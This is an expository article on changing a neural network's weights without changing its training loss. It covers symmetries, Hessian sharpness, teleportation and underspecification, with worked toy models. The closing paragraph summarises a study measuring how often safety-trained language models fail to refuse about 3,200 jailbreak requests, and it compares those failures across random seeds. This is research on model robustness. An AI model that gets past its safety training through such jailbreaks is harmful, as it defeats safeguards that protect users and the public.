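# Changing the safety-relevant properties of a neural network without changing its training loss

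## What it means to change a network without changing its training loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic that use the weights, and returns an output, such as a list of probabilities for the possible labels. Training is the search for good weights. It uses a set of examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from the known answer. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples.

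Engineers lower the training loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise as that weight increased. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. The run ends when the loss has more or less stopped falling, and it produces one setting of the weights.

Many other settings of the weights give the same training loss, but they are not all equally safe. Two networks with equal loss can differ in how easily a small change to the input causes an error, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, what they do with unfamiliar inputs, and how they respond to later modification. A *loss-neutral move* is a change of weights that leaves a stated loss unchanged, exactly or within a stated tolerance. The loss must be stated because a move that leaves the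 loss on one data set unchanged can greatly increase it on another. People who disagree about what such moves can do are often holding different things fixed.

### Level sets and why they are large

A *level set* is the set of all weight settings that give the same loss. For a network with only two weights, the loss can be pictured as a landscape where the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the height. A level set is then a contour line.

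If a network has K weights, fixing its loss at some value above the minimum imposes one equation on K unknowns, which generally leaves a surface of K − 1 dimensions. Staying on this surface guarantees little about the network's behavior, because it fixes only the average loss over the training data. A language model could stay on it while getting better at French and worse at chemistry.

A stricter requirement is that the network's output on every training example stay the same. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, note that at the minimum of the loss, N training examples impose at most N conditions on the K weights. A network with far more weights than examples therefore has, locally, at least K − N directions in which its weights can move without changing those outputs. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a corresponding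 theorem for squared error and networks built from smooth functions. Each example alone confines the weights to a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Where N such surfaces cross cleanly, their intersection has K − N dimensions, and an arbitrarily small change to the data is enough to make them cross cleanly. The theorem allows the intersection to be empty, but Cooper also constructed zero-loss weights for a family of networks whose last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. When each example has b outputs, each output counts as a condition, so the dimension becomes K − bN, as in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020).

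Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. This loss never reaches exactly zero, so the theorem does not apply directly. The counting still holds, at least to first order, because it concerns the outputs and not the loss.

There is no such guarantee, though, for a network with fewer weights than conditions, which describes many large language models. Such a network can still have room to change without changing its training loss, because real data are repetitive. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network of 4,810 weights on some 1,800 small images of handwritten digits, with ten outputs for each image, which makes far more conditions than weights. They tracked how small changes to the starting weights affected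 the trained weights, and found about 3,000 directions in which training left the change almost unaltered. Moving the trained weights along those directions had virtually no effect on predictions for digits outside the training set. Nearly all of these directions disappeared when they trained on white noise instead of digits, so the freedom came from the structure of the data.

### Curvature, sharpness and the null space

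At a minimum every slope is zero, so the gradient no longer distinguishes one direction from another. Curvature does. The *Hessian* is the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss, and for a small change δ of the weights at a minimum it gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The matrix has a set of special directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number attached, its eigenvalue. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². Directions with large eigenvalues are sharp, and directions with eigenvalues near zero are flat. Under Cooper's conditions the split is exact: at a zero-loss setting the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue for each training example, and all the others are zero.

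*Sharpness* is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The most common measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and another is the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) also discusses a measure that needs no derivatives, which is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the current weights, divided by one plus the loss. A flat solution has low sharpness on whichever measure is in use.

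The *null space* consists of the directions in which changing the weights does not affect a given set of outputs, to first order. If the loss is squared error and the network fits its data perfectly, these are exactly the directions in which the loss has zero curvature, as measured by its Hessian.

### Three kinds of loss-neutral move

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) classifies network changes that don't affect training loss according to what they preserve and on which inputs. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing three cases.

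An *exact symmetry* is a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same on every possible input. The simplest example in a real network is swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections. A *data-dependent move* keeps the outputs the same on a particular set of examples, usually the training data, but may change them on other inputs. An *approximate move* changes the loss or the outputs by less than some tolerance. As Zhao and colleagues point out, every exact symmetry preserves the outputs and the average loss on any data set. A change that preserves them on one data set need not be an exact symmetry, and two models small enough to work by hand show why this difference matters.

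### Different weights, same function

The model f = abx has one input, x, and two weights in a row, a and b. In the training data, the target output equals the input, so the target is ab = 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The zero-loss settings form a hyperbola that includes both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Because the output depends on a and b only through their product, these two models agree on every input, and going from one to the other is an exact symmetry.

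The Hessian at any point of the hyperbola has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The larger eigenvalue, the sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, treats the general case of a loss that depends on the product of two weights, and notes that the curve of minima contains arbitrarily sharp points. All the models on the hyperbola compute the same function, but their sharpness predicts how much the loss rises when the weights change. Adding 0.05 to each weight raises the product from 1 to 1.10 in the first model and to 1.51 in the second, whose loss is then about 25 times as high as the first's.

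Two operations common in practice have an effect similar to adding 0.05 to every weight. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on new data, for instance to turn a general language model into a customer-service assistant. *Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. This shifts each weight slightly, to the nearest value the new format allows. The table shows the results of applying each operation to both models, with a new target of ab = 2 for fine-tuning.

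| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Output after adding 0.05 to each weight | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Output after one fine-tuning step, step size 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Output after one fine-tuning step, step size 0.1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |
| Output after rounding each weight to the nearest 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

With the small step size, the sharp model learns the new task at once, while the flat model has hardly begun. With the larger step size, the flat model improves steadily and the sharp model overshoots wildly. The classical condition for gradient descent to settle at a minimum, which Gan sets out, is a step size below 2 divided by the sharpness. On the original loss, that limit is 1 for the weights (1, 1) and about 0.02 for (10, 0.1). Rounding ruins the sharp model because 0.1 becomes 0, but this effect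 is larger in the toy example than it would usually be in practice. Practical quantization usually fits a separate scale to each layer or block of weights, and a separate scale for each of these two weights would have prevented the failure.

### Same loss, different function

The second model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has two inputs and a weight for each. Suppose both inputs equal the desired output y in every training example. The model then outputs (w₁ + w₂)y on this data, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its Hessian is the mean of y² times the 2×2 matrix of ones, whatever the weights are. The Hessian's flat direction is (1, −1), and the loss stays at zero along the straight line in that direction from (0.5, 0.5) to (5, −4). Because the Hessian is the same at both ends, no measurement of curvature on the training data could distinguish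 them.

The weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) give very different models off the training data. On the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 5, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. This is a minimal example of underspecification, where the data and loss don't determine which of several differently behaving models training will produce.

The two models also respond differently to small changes in familiar inputs. If each of the two inputs changes by at most e, the output changes by at most e times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is e for (0.5, 0.5) and 9e for (5, −4). With e = 0.1, the training input (1, 1) can become (1.1, 0.9), and the second model's output rises from 1 to 1.9 while the first's stays at 1. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*,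 show that for any linear model the worst-case error on an example is the ordinary error plus the size of the permitted change times the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm measures the overall size of the weights, and its form depends on how the change to the input is measured. When each coordinate is limited separately, as here, it is the sum of absolute values. When the ordinary error is zero everywhere on the level set, the worst-case error for a given permitted change depends only on the dual norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, reach the matching conclusion for linear classifiers with more weights than examples. Infinitely many of these classifiers minimize the loss, and the most robust is the one with the smallest dual norm among those that keep every example on the correct side by a fixed margin.

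Real networks have directions like (1, −1) as well. Belrose and Scherlis found about 3,000 directions that had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary digits. On white-noise images, these directions affected predictions about as much as any others, and the difference also largely disappeared on digits with inverted colours. *Theory IIIb* (2018) describes an older experiment in which researchers repeatedly perturbed a trained network's weights at random and retrained it until the training error returned to zero. Retraining corrects only the part of each perturbation that affects predictions on the training data, so the rest accumulates and the weights drift through the null space. Some of the weights grew larger, and the error on test data rose.

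An exact symmetry leaves a network's current behaviour unchanged and can change only how the network responds to later changes to its weights. A data-dependent move can change current behaviour on any input outside the data on which the outputs stayed fixed. The toy models also show that sharpness and robustness can each change without the other. The first model's sharpness rises fiftyfold while its sensitivity to input changes stays the same, and the second model becomes nine times as sensitive at constant sharpness.

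### Moves that are neutral only within a tolerance

Most moves in practice are approximate, partly because level sets bend. In the model f = abx, the flat direction at (1, 1) is (1, −1), but a straight step along it to (1.5, 0.5) gives a product of 0.75 instead of 1. The Hessian describes the loss only up to second order, and higher-order terms matter over a step of that length. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) address this by alternating a small step in a flat direction with a few steps of gradient descent to restore the original outputs. They recompute the flat directions whenever the loss still exceeds a threshold after the repair. Because computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, they count a direction as flat if its eigenvalue is below a set fraction of the largest one, between one ten-millionth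 and one thousandth depending on the experiment.

The training loss is also rarely exactly constant along any direction in weight space. Suppose the training inputs of the two-input model are not quite equal, with x₁ = y + s and x₂ = y − s, where s is random noise with mean zero and a typical size of 0.01. The weights (0.5, 0.5) still have zero loss, but the weights (5, −4) now make an error of 9s on each example, so their loss, which is half the mean squared error, is about 0.004. Moving from the first weights to the second counts as neutral if the tolerance is a rise in loss of 0.01, but not if it is 0.001. In both cases the output for the input (1, 0) changes from 0.5 to 5, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing how much behaviour can change within it.

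The largest network that Huang and colleagues moved in this way was a vision transformer, an image classifier with 22 million weights. They constrained a function-matching loss rather than the training loss. This loss was half the average squared difference between the new outputs and the original ones on 512 photographs of places. While keeping it low, they steered the weights to make the network's internal representations, the numbers in its intermediate layers, as unlike the original's as they could. The weights changed by 1.3% in norm. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, fell by less than 1%, though they had not used it as a constraint. Yet the internal representations ended up less similar to the original's than those of an untrained network. So a small change in the weights can greatly change the internal representations while accuracy stays nearly constant.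 Huang and colleagues caution that agreement on a finite set of images does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones, particularly when these differ in kind.

### How researchers measure what changes

Four properties recur in this research. Sharpness is a property of the weights, given a loss and a data set. The other three are properties of the function the network computes, so exact symmetries cannot change them.

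*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on inputs that someone has slightly altered to cause errors. Faghri and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as any change to the input, no larger than a chosen limit, that changes the model's prediction. Researchers choose both the limit and how to measure size, and a network can resist one sort of alteration but fail against another. Finding the worst alteration is hard for anything beyond a linear model. Published figures generally come from a particular attack that searches approximately, so they can overstate a network's robustness.

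*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model can be highly accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse.

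*Out-of-distribution behaviour* is what the model does with data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from a different hospital's scanner or questions in a language that was rare in training. Data can differ in endlessly many ways, so no single number can measure this behaviour. One common test is whether the model is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network of about 44,000 weights on handwritten digits, then drew 100 further settings of the weights using a procedure that settles only at minima of the training loss (which here included a term for prior assumptions about the weights). They pooled the predictions of 20 settings at a time and scored how well these distinguished digits from other kinds of images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.96 or higher on each of three unfamiliar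 data sets. The best competing method, which explores regions of low loss without having to reach a minimum, scored between 0.85 and 0.94.

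## Exact symmetries, where different weights compute the same function

An exact symmetry preserves any loss computed from the network's outputs alone. But it can change a training loss that includes weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights. A symmetry that makes some weights larger and others smaller will usually change this penalty.

### The main symmetries

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

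f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately. Row i of W₁ holds the weights coming into hidden unit i, and column i of W₂ holds the weights going out of it.

Reordering the hidden units along with their weights corresponds, for a permutation matrix P, to the change

W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹.

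A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings, each a separate point in weight space. Reordering the units only relabels the axes of that space, so the Hessian's eigenvalues and the sharpness don't change.

Rescaling, by contrast, can change the sharpness, as in the toy model f = abx, because it stretches some axes of weight space and shrinks others. The popular ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c therefore preserves the output. Every hidden unit has its own c, which can vary continuously.

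If there is no activation between two layers, any invertible matrix g can go between them, because W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁). Such pairs of layers occur in the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads compare each position in a text with the others, using "query" and "key" weights, and then combine information from those positions using "value" and "output" weights. If each row of X represents one position, a head computes

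softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ/√d) XW_V W_O,

where d is the width of the head and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The weights enter only through the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. For any invertible g and m, the output therefore survives the changes

W_Q → W_Q g⁻¹, W_K → W_K gᵀ, W_V → W_V m⁻¹, W_O → mW_O.

In a head of width 64, g and m each have 4,096 free entries. Many recent language models allow fewer choices of g, because they rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and g must commute with those rotations.

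In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues also discuss whether the known symmetries are the only ones. For networks with the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve, two weight settings compute the same function only if they differ by permutations and sign flips, provided certain known conditions hold. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every input at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

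The familiar exact symmetries account for only a small part of the ways a ReLU network's weights can change without changing its outputs on the training data. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units has about 670,000 weights, and rescaling gives 1,024 directions in which they can move without changing the function, one for each hidden unit. Fixing the network's ten outputs on 48,000 training images imposes 480,000 conditions, which leaves at least 190,000 directions, nearly all of which can change its outputs on other images.

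### How rescaling makes a solution arbitrarily sharp

A long-standing explanation for why neural networks generalize, or perform well on data they did not train on, is that training finds flat minima. The weights at a flat minimum can be imprecise without raising the loss much, so describing them takes less information, which suggests that the network has memorized fewer accidental details of its training data. Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to show that this explanation fails for most of the usual definitions of flatness.

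Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer at a minimum of the training loss. Multiply all its first-layer weights θ₁ by a positive number α and divide all its second-layer weights θ₂ by α. The function stays the same, but the Hessian becomes

H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D·H(θ₁, θ₂)·D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α in the first-layer positions and α in the second-layer positions. A diagonal entry γ of the first-layer block thus becomes γ/α². The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any of its diagonal entries, so if γ is positive, a small enough α makes the sharpness exceed any chosen number. If the only positive entries are in the second-layer block, a large α does the same. The trace also grows without limit, since at a minimum it is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue.

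Other definitions run into similar trouble:

- **Counting many eigenvalues.** In a deep network, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n of them can be made as large as one likes.
- **Worst loss within a fixed distance.** Rescaling can shrink the first layer until setting it to zero falls within that distance. The network there ignores its input, so the worst loss nearby is at least that of the best constant answer.
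- **Volume of the surrounding low-loss region.** Every minimum scores the same, because rescaling extends each region to infinite volume.

Dinh and colleagues could not find a comparable problem with measuring the worst loss only within a random subspace of the weights.

So for any network that generalizes well, there is another that computes the same function but is sharper than any given network that generalizes badly. Low sharpness in the raw weights therefore can't be what makes a network generalize. It could still help predict generalization among the networks that training actually produces, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments found this pattern. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and cites a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 possible predictors of generalization,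 in which sharpness measures performed best.

These findings are compatible, probably because ordinary training does not move freely among the rescalings. According to the survey, Du and colleagues (2018) showed that when a ReLU network is trained with very small steps, the squared size of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. Networks that start out similarly scaled should therefore end up similarly scaled, which makes their sharpness comparable unless someone has deliberately rescaled one of them.

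### Sharpness measures that symmetries cannot alter

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness differently. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) use a Riemannian metric, a matrix G that defines the length of a small weight change δ as √(δᵀGδ). They measure the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H instead of those of the Hessian H. Ordinary sharpness is the special case where G is the identity matrix.

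Let J be the matrix of derivatives of new weight coordinates, such as the weights' logarithms, with respect to the old ones. At a minimum of the loss, changing to the new coordinates turns H into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The product G⁻¹H becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, so its eigenvalues, trace and determinant stay the same.

This makes sharpness independent of the coordinates, but a symmetry moves the network to a different point in the same coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues leave that case to future work. If G is the identity matrix at both points, rescaling changes the sharpness exactly as it did before.

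A metric unaffected by symmetries has to depend on what the network computes. The Fisher information matrix does, since it measures how strongly each small weight change alters the output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix, and proves that weight changes that preserve the network's function do not affect it.

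The proof requires G to have an inverse, which is a serious restriction. The Fisher matrix has no inverse when a network has a continuous symmetry, because moving along the symmetry doesn't change the outputs and so has zero length under that matrix. ReLU networks, the subject of the original objection, always have such symmetries. Kristiadi and colleagues note more broadly that the Fisher matrix has no inverse in overparameterized networks.

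Ignoring the zero-length directions does not fully solve the problem. When a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, the Hessian is proportional to the Fisher matrix computed on the same data. The trace then equals the number of remaining directions times a constant, however steep they are.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and summed Hᵢᵢ/(Gᵢᵢ + λ), where λ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. One reason is that rescaling a unit multiplies Hᵢᵢ and Gᵢᵢ by the same factor but doesn't change λ. They tested the estimate on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and report that it tracked test performance in ways that ordinary sharpness did not.

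Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, avoid the missing inverse with a quotient construction. They treat all the weight settings connected by symmetries as a single point, and measure curvature only for changes that lead from one such point to another. Their clearest example is a network that squares the input to each hidden unit,

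f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)²,

which depends on its weights only through the matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. Curvature measured with respect to Q is the same for all weights that give the same Q. In numerical experiments on this model, they found that curvature in the quotient described the local course of training better than raw curvature did. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, and it excludes those with inactive or duplicate units. The mathematical case for invariant measures is therefore stronger than the evidence from these two studies that they predict generalization in large networks.

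Invariant measures are also unsuitable for predicting the effects of fine-tuning and quantization, because these effects can differ between networks that compute the same function, as in the toy model. Raw sharpness is more informative for this purpose. Spectral deformation, a proposed way of making models hard to fine-tune, relies on equivalent networks responding differently to fine-tuning.

### Teleportation

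Symmetries can also be put to use during training. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, proposed interrupting gradient descent now and then to move the weights to a better place with the same loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an objective. They chose the squared size of the gradient, because with small steps the loss falls at a rate proportional to it.
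2. At scheduled points in training, search the symmetry group, which is the set of all changes that the symmetry allows, for the change g that most increases the objective. For continuous symmetries, they did this by gradient ascent on g, with the weights otherwise held fixed.
3. Apply g to the weights, which leaves the loss where it was.
4. Resume ordinary training from the new weights.

They also proved that the gradient points in the same direction as a step of Newton's method where it is largest on a level set. Newton's method uses the Hessian, so it converges faster but needs more computation per step. Teleportation only approximates this, since the available symmetries usually reach only part of the level set.

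The rescaling can also be chosen to optimize other objectives, such as weight size or sharpness. The survey describes methods that look for the rescaling with the smallest weights, and reports that alternating these rescalings with training improved both speed and test accuracy.

### Why the final model can differ

The simplest case is a ReLU unit whose incoming weights are multiplied by c and whose outgoing weights are divided by c. This divides the gradient for the incoming weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by c. If training takes one step of size η from the rescaled weights and the rescaling is then undone, the incoming weights have moved as if the step size were η/c², and the outgoing weights as if it were ηc².

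Teleporting is therefore equivalent to leaving the weights where they are and changing the step size for each layer. With c = 0.1, the step size becomes 100 times larger for the incoming weights and 100 times smaller for the outgoing weights. The network computes the same function just after teleporting, but the next training step leads to a different function than it would have otherwise. Since many functions fit the training data equally well, training can end at one that generalizes better or worse.

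This explanation applies only if training still changes the weights after teleporting. If the gradient is zero on every training example and there is no weight decay, the weights stay where the exact symmetry moved them, and test performance cannot change. The survey also describes training algorithms designed to behave the same way from any two weight settings that a symmetry connects. With these algorithms, teleporting would make no difference.

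In the main neural network experiments, there was also a second reason for the final model to differ, which is that the moves were not exact symmetries. An arbitrary matrix g generally can't pass through an activation function. To get around this, Zhao and colleagues used the change

W₂ → W₂g⁻¹, W₁ → σ⁻¹(gσ(W₁X))X⁻¹,

where the columns of X are the inputs in one batch of training data. The new W₁ gives exactly the hidden values that the new W₂ needs, but only for that batch. In the terms used earlier, this is a data-dependent move, and it can change the output on any other input straight away.

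### What happened to validation loss

In the 2022 study, Zhao and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 48,000 MNIST images and measured its validation loss on another 12,000 kept out of training. After the first pass through the training data, they teleported four times to increase the gradient, using a different batch of 20 images each time. The training loss then fell much faster. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one small batch at a time, the validation loss changed little. With AdaGrad, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, it got worse. Teleporting with more batches sped up training further but increased overfitting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that regions with large gradients may contain sharp minima that generalize poorly.

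In a second study, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023), Zhao, Walters and colleagues tested the link to sharpness more directly. They first trained 100 small networks on each of three image data sets and measured sharpness as the average loss after moving the weights in random directions. Its correlation with validation loss was 0.70 on MNIST, 0.79 on a set of clothing images and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the perturbation sizes that gave the highest values. The measure also doesn't subtract the loss at the unperturbed weights, so differences in training loss may contribute to the correlations.

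They then teleported a CIFAR-10 network once, near the end of training, to change its sharpness. Moving to flatter weights improved the validation loss only slightly, and moving to sharper weights had no effect. A strong cause of poor generalization would probably have had a larger effect, so the result fits better with sharpness being mostly a sign of something else. However, the move aimed to preserve the loss only on batches of 2,000 images, and because layers had at most 32 hidden units, it generally could not preserve every output even on those images. Zhao and colleagues say the resulting errors acted like a partial restart of training, which made the effect of sharpness harder to see.

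Another objective, based on the curvature of the set of minima, had a larger effect. This set is itself a curved surface, and the objective measures how quickly paths along it bend, which is separate from how steeply the loss rises away from it. Teleporting to where the surface bends more lowered the final validation loss, and teleporting to where it bends less raised it. This effect has no settled explanation. Across the 100 trained networks, the correlation between this bending and validation loss was weak, between −0.05 and −0.23. In simple two-dimensional examples, whether more bending helped or hurt depended on the shape of the curve.

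It is also unclear how well teleportation will scale. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, experiments with it have been limited to simple image classification, and larger models and harder tasks remain to be tried. They suggest that a learned rule for where to teleport could reduce the computation needed for the search. The 2023 study had some success with this on small regression problems, where a neural network that proposed both training steps and teleportations reduced the loss faster than one that proposed only the steps. But in *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zamir, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a learned optimizer consistently did better without teleportation on two families of two-variable test functions. They suggest that a rule that helps on one set of problems may hurt on another.

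The survey also proposes searching among weight settings related by symmetry for one that loses less accuracy under quantization. An exact symmetry could help without further training, because the effect of rounding depends on the weights' values, which the symmetry changes.

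## Equal training loss, different behaviour on new data

Two networks that fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data compute different functions, so an exact symmetry, which leaves a network's outputs unchanged, cannot turn one into the other. The easiest way to produce such a pair is to train the same network twice with different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, usually the initial weights and the order of the examples. A run with a new seed typically ends at quite different weights with about the same loss.

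### Underspecification and stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how this freedom affects models meant for practical use. They call a training recipe underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. The models they compare therefore have similar held-out scores, but not necessarily equal training loss.

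D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.45 and D = 4 days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 12%. When they fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

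Models also fail on new data for the more familiar reason that their training data favour the wrong cue. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every model trained on those images should have much the same fault. If identical training runs produce models with different faults, the data must not have determined which cue a model uses.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences with stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test score does not measure. A stress test can compare accuracy across subgroups, measure performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one input feature that should not affect the output and check whether it does.

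In one case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained network. They tested both groups on heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

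| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, accuracy varied over 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 as it did on ordinary images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Still, the drop shared by all the copies, from 76% to about 20%, was much larger than the differences between them, so choosing the best of the 50 copies would have recovered only a small part of it. Average accuracy also understates the variation, because two models can make the same number of errors on different images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary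 test images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

The second case concerned gender stereotypes in BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. In each sentence of the stress test, a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, and the context settled which. For each profession, the test measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted the model's answer. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. High accuracy therefore didn't require the strongest stereotypes, although none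 of the 100 models was free of them.

D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers should add criteria for choosing among equally accurate models, and that doing so need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, a later cancer stage never improves a patient's chance of survival, but models trained on the records sometimes predicted that it did. The researchers surveyed clinicians about such expectations, trained models with them as constraints, and reported that this did not compromise performance. Their main models were ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks.

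### What later work adds

Changing the seed reaches only a small share of the models that fit the training data, because every run uses the same network design and training method. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for different models directly by training several together and penalizing them for responding to the same changes in the input. For two models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which measure how fast each model's output changes with each part of the input. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images, since the models could otherwise keep the first penalty low without differing on any real photograph. On a task of answering questions about images, they obtained three models that gave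 the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image.

Teney and colleagues also proposed a measure called the degree of underspecification. They consider the largest group of models that all fit the training and validation data but disagree with one another on nearly every unfamiliar input. The degree of underspecification is the share of all possible models, by volume, that belong to this group. They state this definition for yes-or-no tasks, where it is too strict if taken literally, because at least two of any three models must give the same answer on each input. In practice, they use the number of models they can train under the penalties as an indication of the degree.

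For language models, the effect of the seed seems to depend on size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The models quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged. Larger models later slowly converged again, but smaller ones did not.

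Average agreement between models can hide differences that matter for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 models with a billion weights each, pretrained on 25 data sets with three seeds per data set. They ran the same safety training twice, separately, on each model to produce 150 models, then recorded how often each one failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests written to get around its training. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984 across these requests. The correlation was 0.811 for models from runs on the same data with different seeds, barely higher than the 0.779 for runs on different data.

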